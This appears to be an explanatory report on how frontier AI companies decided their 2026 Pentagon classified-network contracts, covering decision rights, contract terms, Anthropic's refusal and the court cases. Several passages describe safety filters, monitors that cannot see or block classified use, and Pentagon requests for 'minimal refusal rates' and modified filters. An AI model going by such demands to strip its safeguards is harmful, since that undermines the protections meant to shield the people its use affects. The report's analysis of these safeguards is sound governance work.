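# Internal governance failures at AI companies: how contracts and ethical commitments are decided without senior technical staff

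## Who decides inside an AI company, and when exclusion is a failure

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell access to these models to businesses and, increasingly, to governments. They also publish promises about what customers may not do with the models and how the company will test them before release. A few executives decide which contracts to sign and which promises to keep, rewrite or drop. Senior technical staff are the experienced engineers, researchers and technical executives who build, test and secure the models. They have to make the promises work, but they often have no formal part in either decision.

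This arrangement came under public dispute in 2026, after OpenAI and Google agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks. These networks handle secret information, and a supplier usually cannot observe what happens on them. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior hardware leader at OpenAI, resigned in March over what she called "a governance concern first and foremost", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI hardware leader resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026). In April, Google employees, including AI researchers, learned of their company's agreement from news stories shared in group chats, according to Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*.

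Neither fact proves that anything went wrong. Companies routinely sign contracts without asking their engineers, and people who dislike a customer tend to also find fault with how the company made the sale. Calling exclusion a failure requires a standard that supporters of both agreements could also accept.

### Decision rights on paper

Decision rights are the rules, written or customary, on who may propose, review, approve, block or reverse a decision. Most of the written ones are in frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which a developer sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards, and who decides. The table draws on OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Google's *Progress Report* (2026) on responsible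 AI. Some of these texts were published after the Pentagon agreements.

"Contract" means signing a large government contract, and "commitment" means changing a published safety commitment. A company's name in a cell means that its documents give that role to that body. A question mark means that no company's documents do so for either decision.

| | Proposes | Advises | Approves | Can block or reverse | Gets notice |
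|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Commitment: OpenAI, Anthropic | ? | Commitment: OpenAI | ? | ? |
| Sales or public-sector unit | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Legal | Commitment: OpenAI | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Policy | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Research leadership | Commitment: OpenAI | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Internal review body | Commitment: OpenAI, Anthropic | Commitment: OpenAI. Contract: Anthropic | ? | ? | ? |
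| Board | ? | ? | Commitment: Anthropic | Commitment: OpenAI | Commitment: OpenAI |

Only one of the table's thirty-five cells concerns a contract, and the "body" in it is a single person, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer. The officer is responsible for carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and reviews major contracts for consistency with it. Anthropic does not specify whether the officer can stop a contract that fails this review. The policy deals with catastrophic risk, so a contract for surveillance work could well pass.

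OpenAI and Google publish who approves the release of a model. At OpenAI, a committee of employees called the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or their designee makes the final decision. At Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, a Launch Review forum approves releases. But selling an existing model to a new customer may not require a new release. OpenAI's group also assesses only three kinds of danger (biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research), so domestic surveillance is outside its remit.

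Changes to commitments are better documented. OpenAI lists who may propose an update to its governance framework, including the heads of safety systems and of preparedness, and puts its lawyers in charge of the process. Changes to its older Preparedness Framework go from the Safety Advisory Group to the chief executive, and the board may reverse the result. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake that elects part of the board. Google is not in the table because Google DeepMind leaves the review of updates to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies" without naming them. Experts convened for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) similarly complained that they could not tell which body at Google DeepMind can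 halt a release independently of the executives.

All of these procedures cover changes to the frameworks. Companies typically set out their red lines (uses they say they will not permit, such as autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance) in a usage policy or a statement of principles instead. The frameworks do not specify who may change those red lines.

A question mark is weak evidence about what happens inside a company. Google describes its responsibilities as "clearly defined and allocated across all levels of the organization", and a company of that size certainly has rules on who may sign what. But outsiders cannot check those rules, and the company's own engineers may also be unable to find out whether anyone technical had to see a contract.

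### The case for asking the engineers

In a contract with a military customer, an AI company may promise to use its safety stack (the filters, refusal training and monitoring in and around a model) to keep the customer within agreed limits. Whether the stack can do that is an empirical question. An analyst who asks a model to summarise ten thousand messages types much the same request whether the senders are foreign soldiers or American citizens, and a filter that sees only the text may be unable to tell the two cases apart.

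Monitoring raises a similar difficulty. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI treats monitoring as a safeguard if it catches misuse within an acceptable time, and proposes to measure how often detectors miss harmful requests or flag innocent ones. Those measurements come from services the company can watch, but it may see nothing on a classified network. The people who built the monitors are the ones who know how much of the protection would remain there.

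The same people also carry out the promise. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote after the April agreement that Google "commits to modify safety filters" for the government, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). If he read the terms correctly, a technical team has to modify those filters. A company that consults that team only after signing may discover that the change is harder than the negotiators assumed, or that it also weakens protections they meant to keep. It may also find that the people it needs would rather leave than make the change.

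Within days of announcing its agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI was renegotiating it to add explicit prohibitions on domestic surveillance, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*. Earlier review might have made the renegotiation unnecessary. The case shows how haste can cause problems, but it is less clear evidence for consulting engineers in particular, because a missing prohibition is a drafting fault that a careful lawyer could have caught as easily as a researcher.

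### The case against asking everyone

Secrecy is the most obvious objection. Parts of a defence agreement may be classified, most employees hold no clearance, and a customer in the middle of a negotiation expects discretion, which large technology companies are bad at maintaining. Four days after OpenAI confirmed its agreement, its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to staff at an internal meeting. A Bloomberg story, which NDTV ran as *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*, reported his remarks from a person familiar with the meeting, and Tom's Guide's *Leaked transcript* covered a transcript of them. An executive who expects leaks has a reason to tell staff less.

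The need for speed can also limit consultation. Altman admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed" but said OpenAI had moved quickly to calm the confrontation between the Pentagon and Anthropic, according to Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (2026). A month of staff consultation would have defeated that purpose, whether or not it justified the rush.

Executives also answer to a board and to the law for the contracts they sign, whereas nobody answers for a decision shared among several hundred people. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for keeping people in control of frontier AI, calls for an identifiable person behind every consequential decision for much the same reason. Having a committee does not guarantee that there is such a person. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives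 one company's framework 90 per cent for having a management risk committee and zero for naming the owner of each risk.

The strongest objection to giving technical staff a say is that they lack a mandate. Knowing how a refusal filter works doesn't give someone special authority on whether the United States should strike a particular target. Altman told his staff that they might think one military operation good and another bad, but "you don't get to weigh in on that." Technical staff also don't all agree. More than 600 Google employees signed a letter against the company's negotiations, but they were a small part of its workforce.

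These are good reasons not to hold a staff referendum, but much weaker reasons not to show the terms to three or four engineers who hold clearances. A company that puts its model on a classified network will probably need such people anyway. The mandate objection is also compatible with seeking expert advice. By Altman's account, the Pentagon was willing to hear what OpenAI knew about the technology's applications but did not want the company's opinion of its operations. Advice on whether a safeguard works is the kind the Pentagon was willing to hear.

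### A test of process

A fair test has to separate how a company decided from what it decided. Three questions do most of the work:

1. Did someone able to judge the safeguards review the terms before signature?
2. Did management tell staff the truth?
3. Did the company record and explain any change of commitment?

An "any lawful use" contract term lets the government use a model for every purpose the law allows, with no further limits set by the company. A company could accept this term and still pass on all three counts if its engineers read the draft and warned that the filters would not hold, the chief executive overruled them in writing, and the company published the change to its usage policy along with the reasons. Another company could turn down the Pentagon and still fail if its managers told staff that there were no talks while the talks were going on.

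For a review before signature to be meaningful, the reviewer needs the actual text, enough technical knowledge to say what the safety stack will and will not do, and an answer to any objection before the company is bound. Seniority alone does not qualify someone. A vice-president of research who has never worked on deployment may be a worse judge than a mid-level engineer who has. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn of a less visible failure, in which the company records objections only after the decision, when they can no longer affect it.

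Managers can be truthful with staff without telling them everything. They may decline to discuss a negotiation, but they may not give assurances they know to be false or leave an earlier assurance uncorrected once it is no longer true. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* that OpenAI's staff heard at a Friday afternoon all-hands meeting that an agreement was emerging, hours before the company announced it. Such notice can be honest and still come too late for anyone to act on it.

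The question about commitments is meant to identify silent policy shifts, in which a company changes a stated commitment, or how it applies one, without notice or explanation to those who rely on it. The companies have already agreed to give notice and explanation when they change their frameworks. OpenAI commits to publishing material changes to its governance framework, with justifications, within 30 days. Anthropic commits to publishing a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, with a log of the differences. But a contract can change what a red line means in practice without changing the text of either document, and neither commitment covers that case.

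Judging the decision by its record also has a practical advantage. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a review should ask whether decision-makers disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and did not retaliate against the critic. If reviewers punish bad outcomes instead, they say, people avoid hard cases, like a surgeon who refuses very sick patients to keep his death rate down. They would also allow a record's contents to be classified but never its existence, which answers much of the secrecy objection. No frontier developer is known to have tried their scheme, so its practical merits are still debatable.

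A company can document a terrible decision thoroughly and still pass this test, so some critics will find it too lenient. The test has to allow this if both sides are going to use it. Whether a democracy's armed forces should have unrestricted use of commercial AI is a political question that good procedure inside OpenAI or Google won't settle.

### What the evidence is made of

Outsiders can apply these questions only to the evidence that reaches them, and each kind of evidence misleads in a different way. Contracts are the best guide to what a customer may do, but the public usually has only excerpts, which can leave out a definition or later amendment that changes what is allowed. A contract also doesn't show which engineers read the draft.

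Company statements are on the record and usually checked carefully, but the company chooses which question to answer. After Kalinowski resigned, OpenAI stated that she had been responsible for hardware and operations within its robotics division, had not led all of robotics and was not a researcher, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026). This correction is a reason not to treat her as a witness on how well the model's safeguards work. But her complaint was that the company had announced a deal before defining its guardrails, and her job title has no bearing on whether it did.

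Leaked memos and transcripts come closer to what managers told their staff. But someone chose what to leak, and a chief executive who expects a leak is speaking partly to the press and the customer.

People who have left can describe events that no document records, but they saw only part of what happened. Turner resigned in June and published his account as *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. He has first-hand knowledge of his own efforts, including a 25-page proposal that senior policy staff never answered, but he has to infer what happened among the executives. He writes that he is "comfortable guessing" that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist at the time, did not even threaten to resign, because otherwise he would expect the deal to contain some binding provisions. He may be right, but the contract would look the same if Dean had threatened to resign and lost,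 or had argued for limits in some other way.

Departing critics are over-represented in this evidence, because someone who thought the agreement sensible, or had no opinion, has little reason to write an essay about it. A few critics spoke while still employed, including Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI who dismissed his employer's additional restrictions as "window dressing", but they too had objections. Executives rarely describe their deliberations, and when they do, it is usually in reply to criticism, as in Altman's public question-and-answer session on the weekend after the deal.

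The gaps affect some of the three questions more than others. Anyone can compare two versions of a published policy and see whether the company explained the difference. Showing that managers misled staff requires records of both what the managers said and what they were doing at the time. It is hardest to establish whether technical staff reviewed a contract before it was signed, because an engineer who approved a classified draft would probably not be free to say so. Silence about such a review is therefore weak evidence that none took place. A company that did conduct one could remove the doubt by disclosing only that fact.

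## How a military AI contract is made, amended and put into use

At several points in a military AI contract, a company can ask its engineers what a model can safely do. The customer makes a request, and the company's public-sector unit answers it. Lawyers and policy staff review the terms, and an executive signs. Later, the parties amend the agreement, someone installs the model on a classified network, and the customer may ask for looser safeguards. Outsiders can learn a fair amount about the requests and the results, but much less about who gave advice.

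### The first agreements

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) brings AI into the armed forces. In July, CDAO (2025) announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI had received its award in June, when Breaking Defense (2025) quoted an official promising deals with other companies within weeks. At signing, the Pentagon committed only $1.9 million of OpenAI's possible $200 million, according to GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*.

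The news site The Intercept later sued for the paperwork and obtained more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that the four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". They also promised to send engineers and policy experts to simulated crises and to brief the Pentagon on the risks of their future models. In exchange, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats.

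These clauses give the companies' engineers work to do after the contract is signed, but they are no evidence that any engineer read the draft. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to the risk briefings in particular, telling The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the dangers of their own products. The developers probably know more about their next models than anyone at the Pentagon does, which is a reason to check their forecasts independently.

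DefenseScoop reported that a unit called OpenAI Public Sector held the contract for OpenAI. A unit like this needs to know which version of a model the customer will get, where it will run, and which safeguards work there. The award notice names the unit but nobody in it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the unit had this knowledge itself or got it from OpenAI's research staff.

### A contract with few default rules

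HigherGov's database of federal awards lists OpenAI's deal as an "other transaction agreement" (*HQ08832590012*). Such agreements fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rulebook that gives most federal purchases standard clauses and a way to settle disputes. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, explains that the guardrails are therefore whatever the parties negotiate, subject to federal law. Under an ordinary contract, according to *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026), a company that thinks the government is breaking the terms must usually keep working and claim money later. That procedure applies to an other transaction agreement only if the parties wrote it in.

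There are good reasons to buy AI this way, because the technology changes every few months and a standard clause written for software licences may fit it badly. But if the negotiators leave out a procedure for suspending service during a dispute, no default clause fills the gap. A reviewer therefore has to check for missing terms as well as read the existing ones. Some of the terms that can be missing are technical, such as a right to read usage logs or to update a filter.

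### The demand for "any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the secretary of defense), issued an AI strategy memorandum. He told the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. He also told it to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." Tillipman interprets this second instruction as covering a model's refusals and filters as well as the text of a contract. The Pentagon's later request for fewer refusals supports her interpretation, though the wording also allows a narrower one.

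Hegseth argued that moving too slowly is more dangerous than deploying imperfect systems, and an army facing a fast-moving rival may well have to think so. The commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”* criticises the consequences for oversight. The memorandum classes testing, security authorisation and contracting procedures as "blockers" that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive, while the "any lawful use" wording moves responsibility for managing risk from the supplier to the government. The government would take on this work while the department is losing experienced procurement staff.

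### Anthropic's refusal

The fullest public account of Anthropic's dealings with the Pentagon is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American intelligence and defence agencies had used the company's Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon had used a dedicated version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic held a Top Secret facility clearance, which it received after 18 months of vetting. Its military usage policy was looser than its commercial one, and permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The military policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

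In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two. From December to early March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

Amodei gave technical reasons for the proposed limits. Based on training and testing, Anthropic thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare and feared that in surveillance work it would gather more information about Americans than the user intended. He told Michael that the limits came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave" and were not meant to second-guess military expertise. He also gave reasons that testing could not settle, including that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible and that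 dropping the limits would betray the company's purpose.

So at this step technical knowledge did reach the customer before anyone signed. The court's account of the facts does not identify the researchers who supplied it or show whether they saw the draft clauses.

On 24 February Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth. Hegseth called their concerns "understandable" but gave them until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If they did not, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February in a public statement on behalf of the company.

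The chief executive conducted the negotiation and announced its outcome. The court's order mentions no board vote or internal review, but it is about the government's conduct and did not need to cover them. He probably talked to his board before risking billions of dollars in revenue.

Anthropic's staff could follow the dispute in the press from January, and Amodei had set out his views on surveillance and autonomous weapons in a public essay that month. The best-known internal message is a memo he reportedly sent to employees on 27 February, after the refusal, which The Information published. In it he called the safeguards in OpenAI's new agreement "safety theater" and some of the messaging about it "straight up lies". He also wrote that Anthropic was out of favour because it had not supported President Trump, had backed AI regulation and had kept its red lines. This gave staff a combative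 explanation, but too late for them to influence the decision. On this evidence, Anthropic's leaders decided to refuse from the top as much as OpenAI's decided to accept.

### The designation and the two court cases

On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. The formal determination followed on 3 March and relied on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here."

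Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that the designation under the first statute was unlawful. The evidence contradicted Michael's warning, because a deployed Claude model does not change and Anthropic cannot access it to alter it or shut it down. The government then argued that the company might poison a future version, but the California court found nothing in the administrative record to explain why the Pentagon's own testing would miss this. Michael heads research and engineering at the Pentagon, so presumably people there could have told him how Claude is installed.

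The second case had the opposite outcome. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The vote was two to one. The majority held that the department "had ample support" for finding a national-security risk in Claude's continued use, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also considered balancing a new technology's risks to be part of the secretary's job, according to the summary of the opinion in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

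On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not answered by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the exclusion stands under one statute, although a judge has found the designation under the other unlawful. A rehearing may make little practical difference, because the Pentagon was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Claude by October, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

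The dispute also affects companies that never went to court, because an engineer there who advises against a military use is now asking the chief executive to risk more than one contract.

### Amendments

The 2025 awards were for prototypes, and later amendments changed the work considerably. The Intercept found new items on the list of what the Pentagon was buying, but their descriptions were redacted.

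The clearest case is OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026, the day the company reportedly finalised its classified-network deal. OpenAI announced the deal that day and published some of its clauses the next. Under the amendment, OpenAI engineers work inside the military and can deploy to "warfighting support settings", including the combatant commands that run operations. The government redacted the amendment's "System Oversight" section in full. HigherGov's note on changes to OpenAI's prototype agreement records a later end date, June 2027 instead of June 2026, and an increase of one dollar in potential value. If this is the same agreement, as seems likely, someone who read only that note would learn that a prototype project would end a year later, but not that it now extended to military commands.

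The same thing can happen inside a company. A new contract often triggers an approval process, while an amendment may go straight to the people who manage the account. Those who approved the original may assume their approval still holds. This is an inference, and OpenAI or Google may review amendments just as strictly. But a judgement about monitoring made for a prototype in the summer of 2025 would not carry over to a classified network, and someone would need to check again which safeguards still worked.

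OpenAI changed its terms again within days, after a public backlash. Tillipman writes that the backlash drove this amendment, rather than a formal legal or governance review. She is judging from outside the company, so there may also have been a review, but the order of events supports her account.

### Inside the classified network

The California court found that Anthropic's role in deployment was to deliver the model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor. Claude also reached users of classified systems through Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform made by the software company Palantir. The terms of such an arrangement may be split between the government's contract with Palantir and Palantir's contract with Anthropic.

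The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operations. They give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its behaviour with baselines and human answers. Anthropic responds to feedback on these tests but does not run or supervise them. Once a model is installed, Anthropic cannot see its prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

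Public documents show that the technical people involved at this step work for the customer and its cloud suppliers. They can judge whether Claude does its job well. Nobody at Anthropic could check whether users were respecting the company's two prohibitions, which existed only as written terms. When Bloomberg asked Amodei whether the company's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know.

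A supplier in this position can still ask questions, but they may be held against it. An unnamed Anthropic executive apparently asked a software vendor about the use of Claude in an operation. Michael cited this as a sign of hostility, although Amodei had assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

OpenAI describes a different arrangement. It says it deploys only through the cloud, controls the safety stack, and can run and update classifiers (programs that flag forbidden uses) to verify that nobody crosses its red lines. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, it also promises that OpenAI engineers with security clearances will help the government. If all this works as described, OpenAI has solved much of Anthropic's problem. Whether it does depends on details that only someone technical could assess, such as how quickly an updated classifier reaches the network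 and what a cleared engineer may report to colleagues without clearance. The redacted oversight section may contain these details.

### Requests to adjust the safeguards

Customers have ordinary reasons to want fewer refusals. A filter that is sensible for the general public can easily get in the way of disease researchers. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix this.

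The Pentagon's request to OpenAI was broader. In a heavily redacted document among the released papers, it sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates" (The Intercept, 2026). Nate Evans, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that this was an early draft, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the final agreement does not include it. The Pentagon also said the papers were drafts released by mistake. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received is marked as a draft. Evans may still be right, since agencies do release the wrong papers, but the Pentagon made the request even if the document was a draft.

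Answering such a request properly takes an engineer. A refusal rate is measured on a set of prompts, so the parties have to agree on whose prompts to use and whether refusing an unlawful request counts against the model. Evans's statement suggests that somebody at OpenAI understood enough to object, but he did not say who. Google's reported commitment to modify its filters for the government raises the same questions.

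### The terms compared

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. It gave almost no further details, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained in a letter to Hegseth. The table compares those three companies' terms with Anthropic's terms before its exclusion.

"Press" means press reports are the only source for a term. "Redacted" means the government blacked out the relevant section. "Unreleased" means The Intercept was still waiting in September for the company's classified-network contract.

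| | OpenAI | Google | xAI | Anthropic (before March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | "All lawful purposes" | "Lawful operational use" | "Lawful operational use" | Included foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations |
| Wording of limits | "Shall not", qualified by existing law and by intent | Unreleased | Unreleased | Flat prohibition of two uses |
| Control of the safety stack | OpenAI, by its own account; oversight section redacted | Google modifies filters for the government (press) | Unreleased | Anthropic trains the model but cannot change it once deployed |
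| Ability to observe use | Yes, by its own account; oversight section redacted | Unreleased | Unreleased | None |
| Right to stop | Full text unpublished | Unreleased | Unreleased | No technical means; offered to help the Pentagon switch supplier |

Any ranking of the four companies would be unreliable because the records for Google and xAI are incomplete. The Intercept found no oversight section in the papers it has from those two companies, but such a section would most likely be in the contracts it has not yet received.

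The choice of verb also matters, because in a contract "shall not" creates a duty, while "should not" can pass for a recommendation. OpenAI's published clauses use "shall not" but qualify it. The company's statement, reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI’s statement on their agreement with the US Department of War*, lists mass domestic surveillance as a red line. The original contract, however, prohibits only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as consistent with existing authorities. Under the March amendment, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance", again consistent with applicable laws. Tillipman points to the word "intentionally". If an analyst used the model to search a large foreign dataset and it also produced profiles of Americans, the parties could argue about whether that was intentional surveillance.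 The government would be the first to interpret the term, and a filter with access only to the text could not settle the matter.

### Who should decide what is lawful

Hegseth argued that the commander-in-chief and the American people should determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. If every supplier sets its own limits, the rules a soldier works under will depend on which software is installed, and an operation may have to wait for a company's approval. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line.

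Amodei conceded much of this, accepting that the Pentagon makes military decisions and saying Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The remaining dispute is whether a supplier may sell a product with fixed limits. Companies routinely turn down business, and the California court noted that the Pentagon is free to choose another vendor. A seller who states the limits in advance and offers to help the customer leave has much less of a veto than Hegseth described, but that veto grows stronger as the customer becomes more dependent on the product. According to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, military commanders relied on Claude so heavily that the administration was ready to use government powers to keep it until it had a replacement.

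The usual reply to Hegseth is that "lawful" rules out very little. As Warren points out, no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The main restraint is the department's own Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and which the department can rewrite. The department also buys large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data. Where Congress has set no rule, an "any lawful use" clause leaves the choice to officials who answer to an elected president but who also want to use the model.

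OpenAI says its contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. Fortune's *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) quotes a critic who found nothing in the released text to prevent such changes, and only the full agreement could settle the question.

The Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act bind the government regardless of a contract's terms, so the reply goes too far if it suggests that no law applies. But courts usually apply these laws long after the event, and a supplier that cannot see how its model is used will rarely know there is anything to challenge.

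Tillipman concludes that Congress and the courts should answer these questions, because neither side's contract drafting was designed to settle them. That is probably right, but it is little help to a company facing an imminent deadline. Until Congress acts, the limits will depend on what each company insists on, and companies can change their minds. In February, Anthropic held out for two restrictions after agreeing to give up most of the others.

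## How OpenAI made its February 2026 agreement

OpenAI settled the terms of its classified-network agreement in about three days, while Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon were collapsing. On 25 February, the day after Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, Altman discussed a deal by phone with Emil Michael, who was also handling the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic. Within a day they had a rough framework, according to *How talks between Anthropic and the Defense Dept. fell apart*, for which Frenkel, Metz and Barnes interviewed a dozen people with knowledge of the talks. OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes, and the Pentagon accepted that OpenAI could build technical limits into them.

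Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that OpenAI's talks about classified use had accelerated during the Anthropic dispute, so they had presumably begun before it. OpenAI says it had earlier stayed out of classified work because its safeguards were not ready, and that it had been working on them since. When Altman later admitted that the deal was rushed, he was probably referring to the last stage, though that was when the parties chose the agreement's wording.

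### What staff knew before the signature

Nobody had signed the agreement by the evening of Thursday 26 February, and Altman said so in a memo to staff that soon reached the press. He wrote that OpenAI was going to "see if there is a deal" for classified use that fitted its principles. He said the company's main red lines were mass surveillance, autonomous lethal weapons and high-stakes automated decisions without a human in the loop. He warned that the outcome might not look good in the short term.

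The next morning he told CNBC that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines and that he was "not sure where this is going to go" (quoted in OPB, *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*, 2026). He had a contract within hours. Anyone at OpenAI who had read Thursday's memo already knew he was negotiating, although Gold's *Some OpenAI staff are fuming about its Pentagon deal* presents the negotiation as something that came out afterwards.

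The memo was less clear about how far the talks had got. If Frenkel and colleagues have the timing right, Altman and Michael had their framework by about the time Altman wrote the memo, yet he mentioned only "some meetings". He was also ambiguous about the terms. He said OpenAI would ask for a contract covering every use except those "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", and gave domestic surveillance as an example. An employee could take this as a promise to exclude surveillance outright, or equally as a statement that surveillance was already illegal, in which case the exception added nothing to "all lawful purposes".

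Friday's staff meeting came just after Trump's order, posted at 3:47 p.m., to stop using Anthropic's products. According to Goldman, Altman told employees that the government would let OpenAI build its own safety stack, would not force it to override a model's refusal, and was willing to put the red lines in the contract. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, and Katrina Mulligan, who runs its national security partnerships, also spoke. One of them said that Amodei had offended the Pentagon's leaders, partly with his blog posts. Staff also heard that foreign surveillance had been the hardest issue for management.

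The contract was still unsigned at that point, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman tells staff at an all-hands that OpenAI is negotiating* (2026). At 10 p.m. Altman was finalising the details with Michael by phone, and he then announced the agreement on X. Employees therefore had about six hours, on a Friday, to object to terms their managers had described to them.

### Whether a safety researcher saw the terms

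The best evidence of a technical review is Thursday's memo, in which Altman wrote that there would be more meetings the next day "with our safety teams before we decide what to do." If those meetings took place, OpenAI consulted safety staff before signing. But the public record does not show whether they took place, who attended, whether anyone there had the draft clauses, or whether a safety researcher reviewed the terms before they were signed.

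Boaz Barak, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who works on safety, is the obvious candidate for someone who read the terms before OpenAI agreed to them. According to The Information, he joined Altman and Mulligan in explaining the deal to worried colleagues. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, Barak (2026) defends the agreement at some length and discusses the excerpts that OpenAI published, but never says that he read the terms beforehand. He may have read them and been unable to say so.

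In its explanation, OpenAI promises "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop", but this refers to running the system after the contract is in force. The company does not mention a role for its Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that oversees safety decisions.

Altman negotiated directly with Michael. Mulligan, a former chief of staff to the secretary of the Army, probably took part too, since she later described what "we" had required the department to write into the contract. Baker's role beyond the staff meeting is unclear. The reports connect only one safety researcher, Barak, with the deal, and only after the announcement.

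### OpenAI's case for the contract

OpenAI published its explanation and some of the clauses on Saturday 28 February, and its executives answered questions on X that night. They argued that control over the system protects the red lines better than contract wording does. "Usage policies, on their own, are not a guarantee of anything," Mulligan wrote, according to Fortune. OpenAI's control came from the safety stack, the cloud-only deployment and the cleared engineers. OpenAI also promised not to supply a model with its "guardrails off" and said it could terminate the contract if the government broke its terms.

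OpenAI relies mainly on running its models in the cloud to keep them out of autonomous weapons. Barak points out that the main appeal of an autonomous drone is that it keeps working when the enemy jams its signal, which requires a model on board. This is a good argument about drones, but it does not cover a model that helps people choose targets. Barak accepts that OpenAI's models may eventually help choose targets, and wants very extensive testing first.

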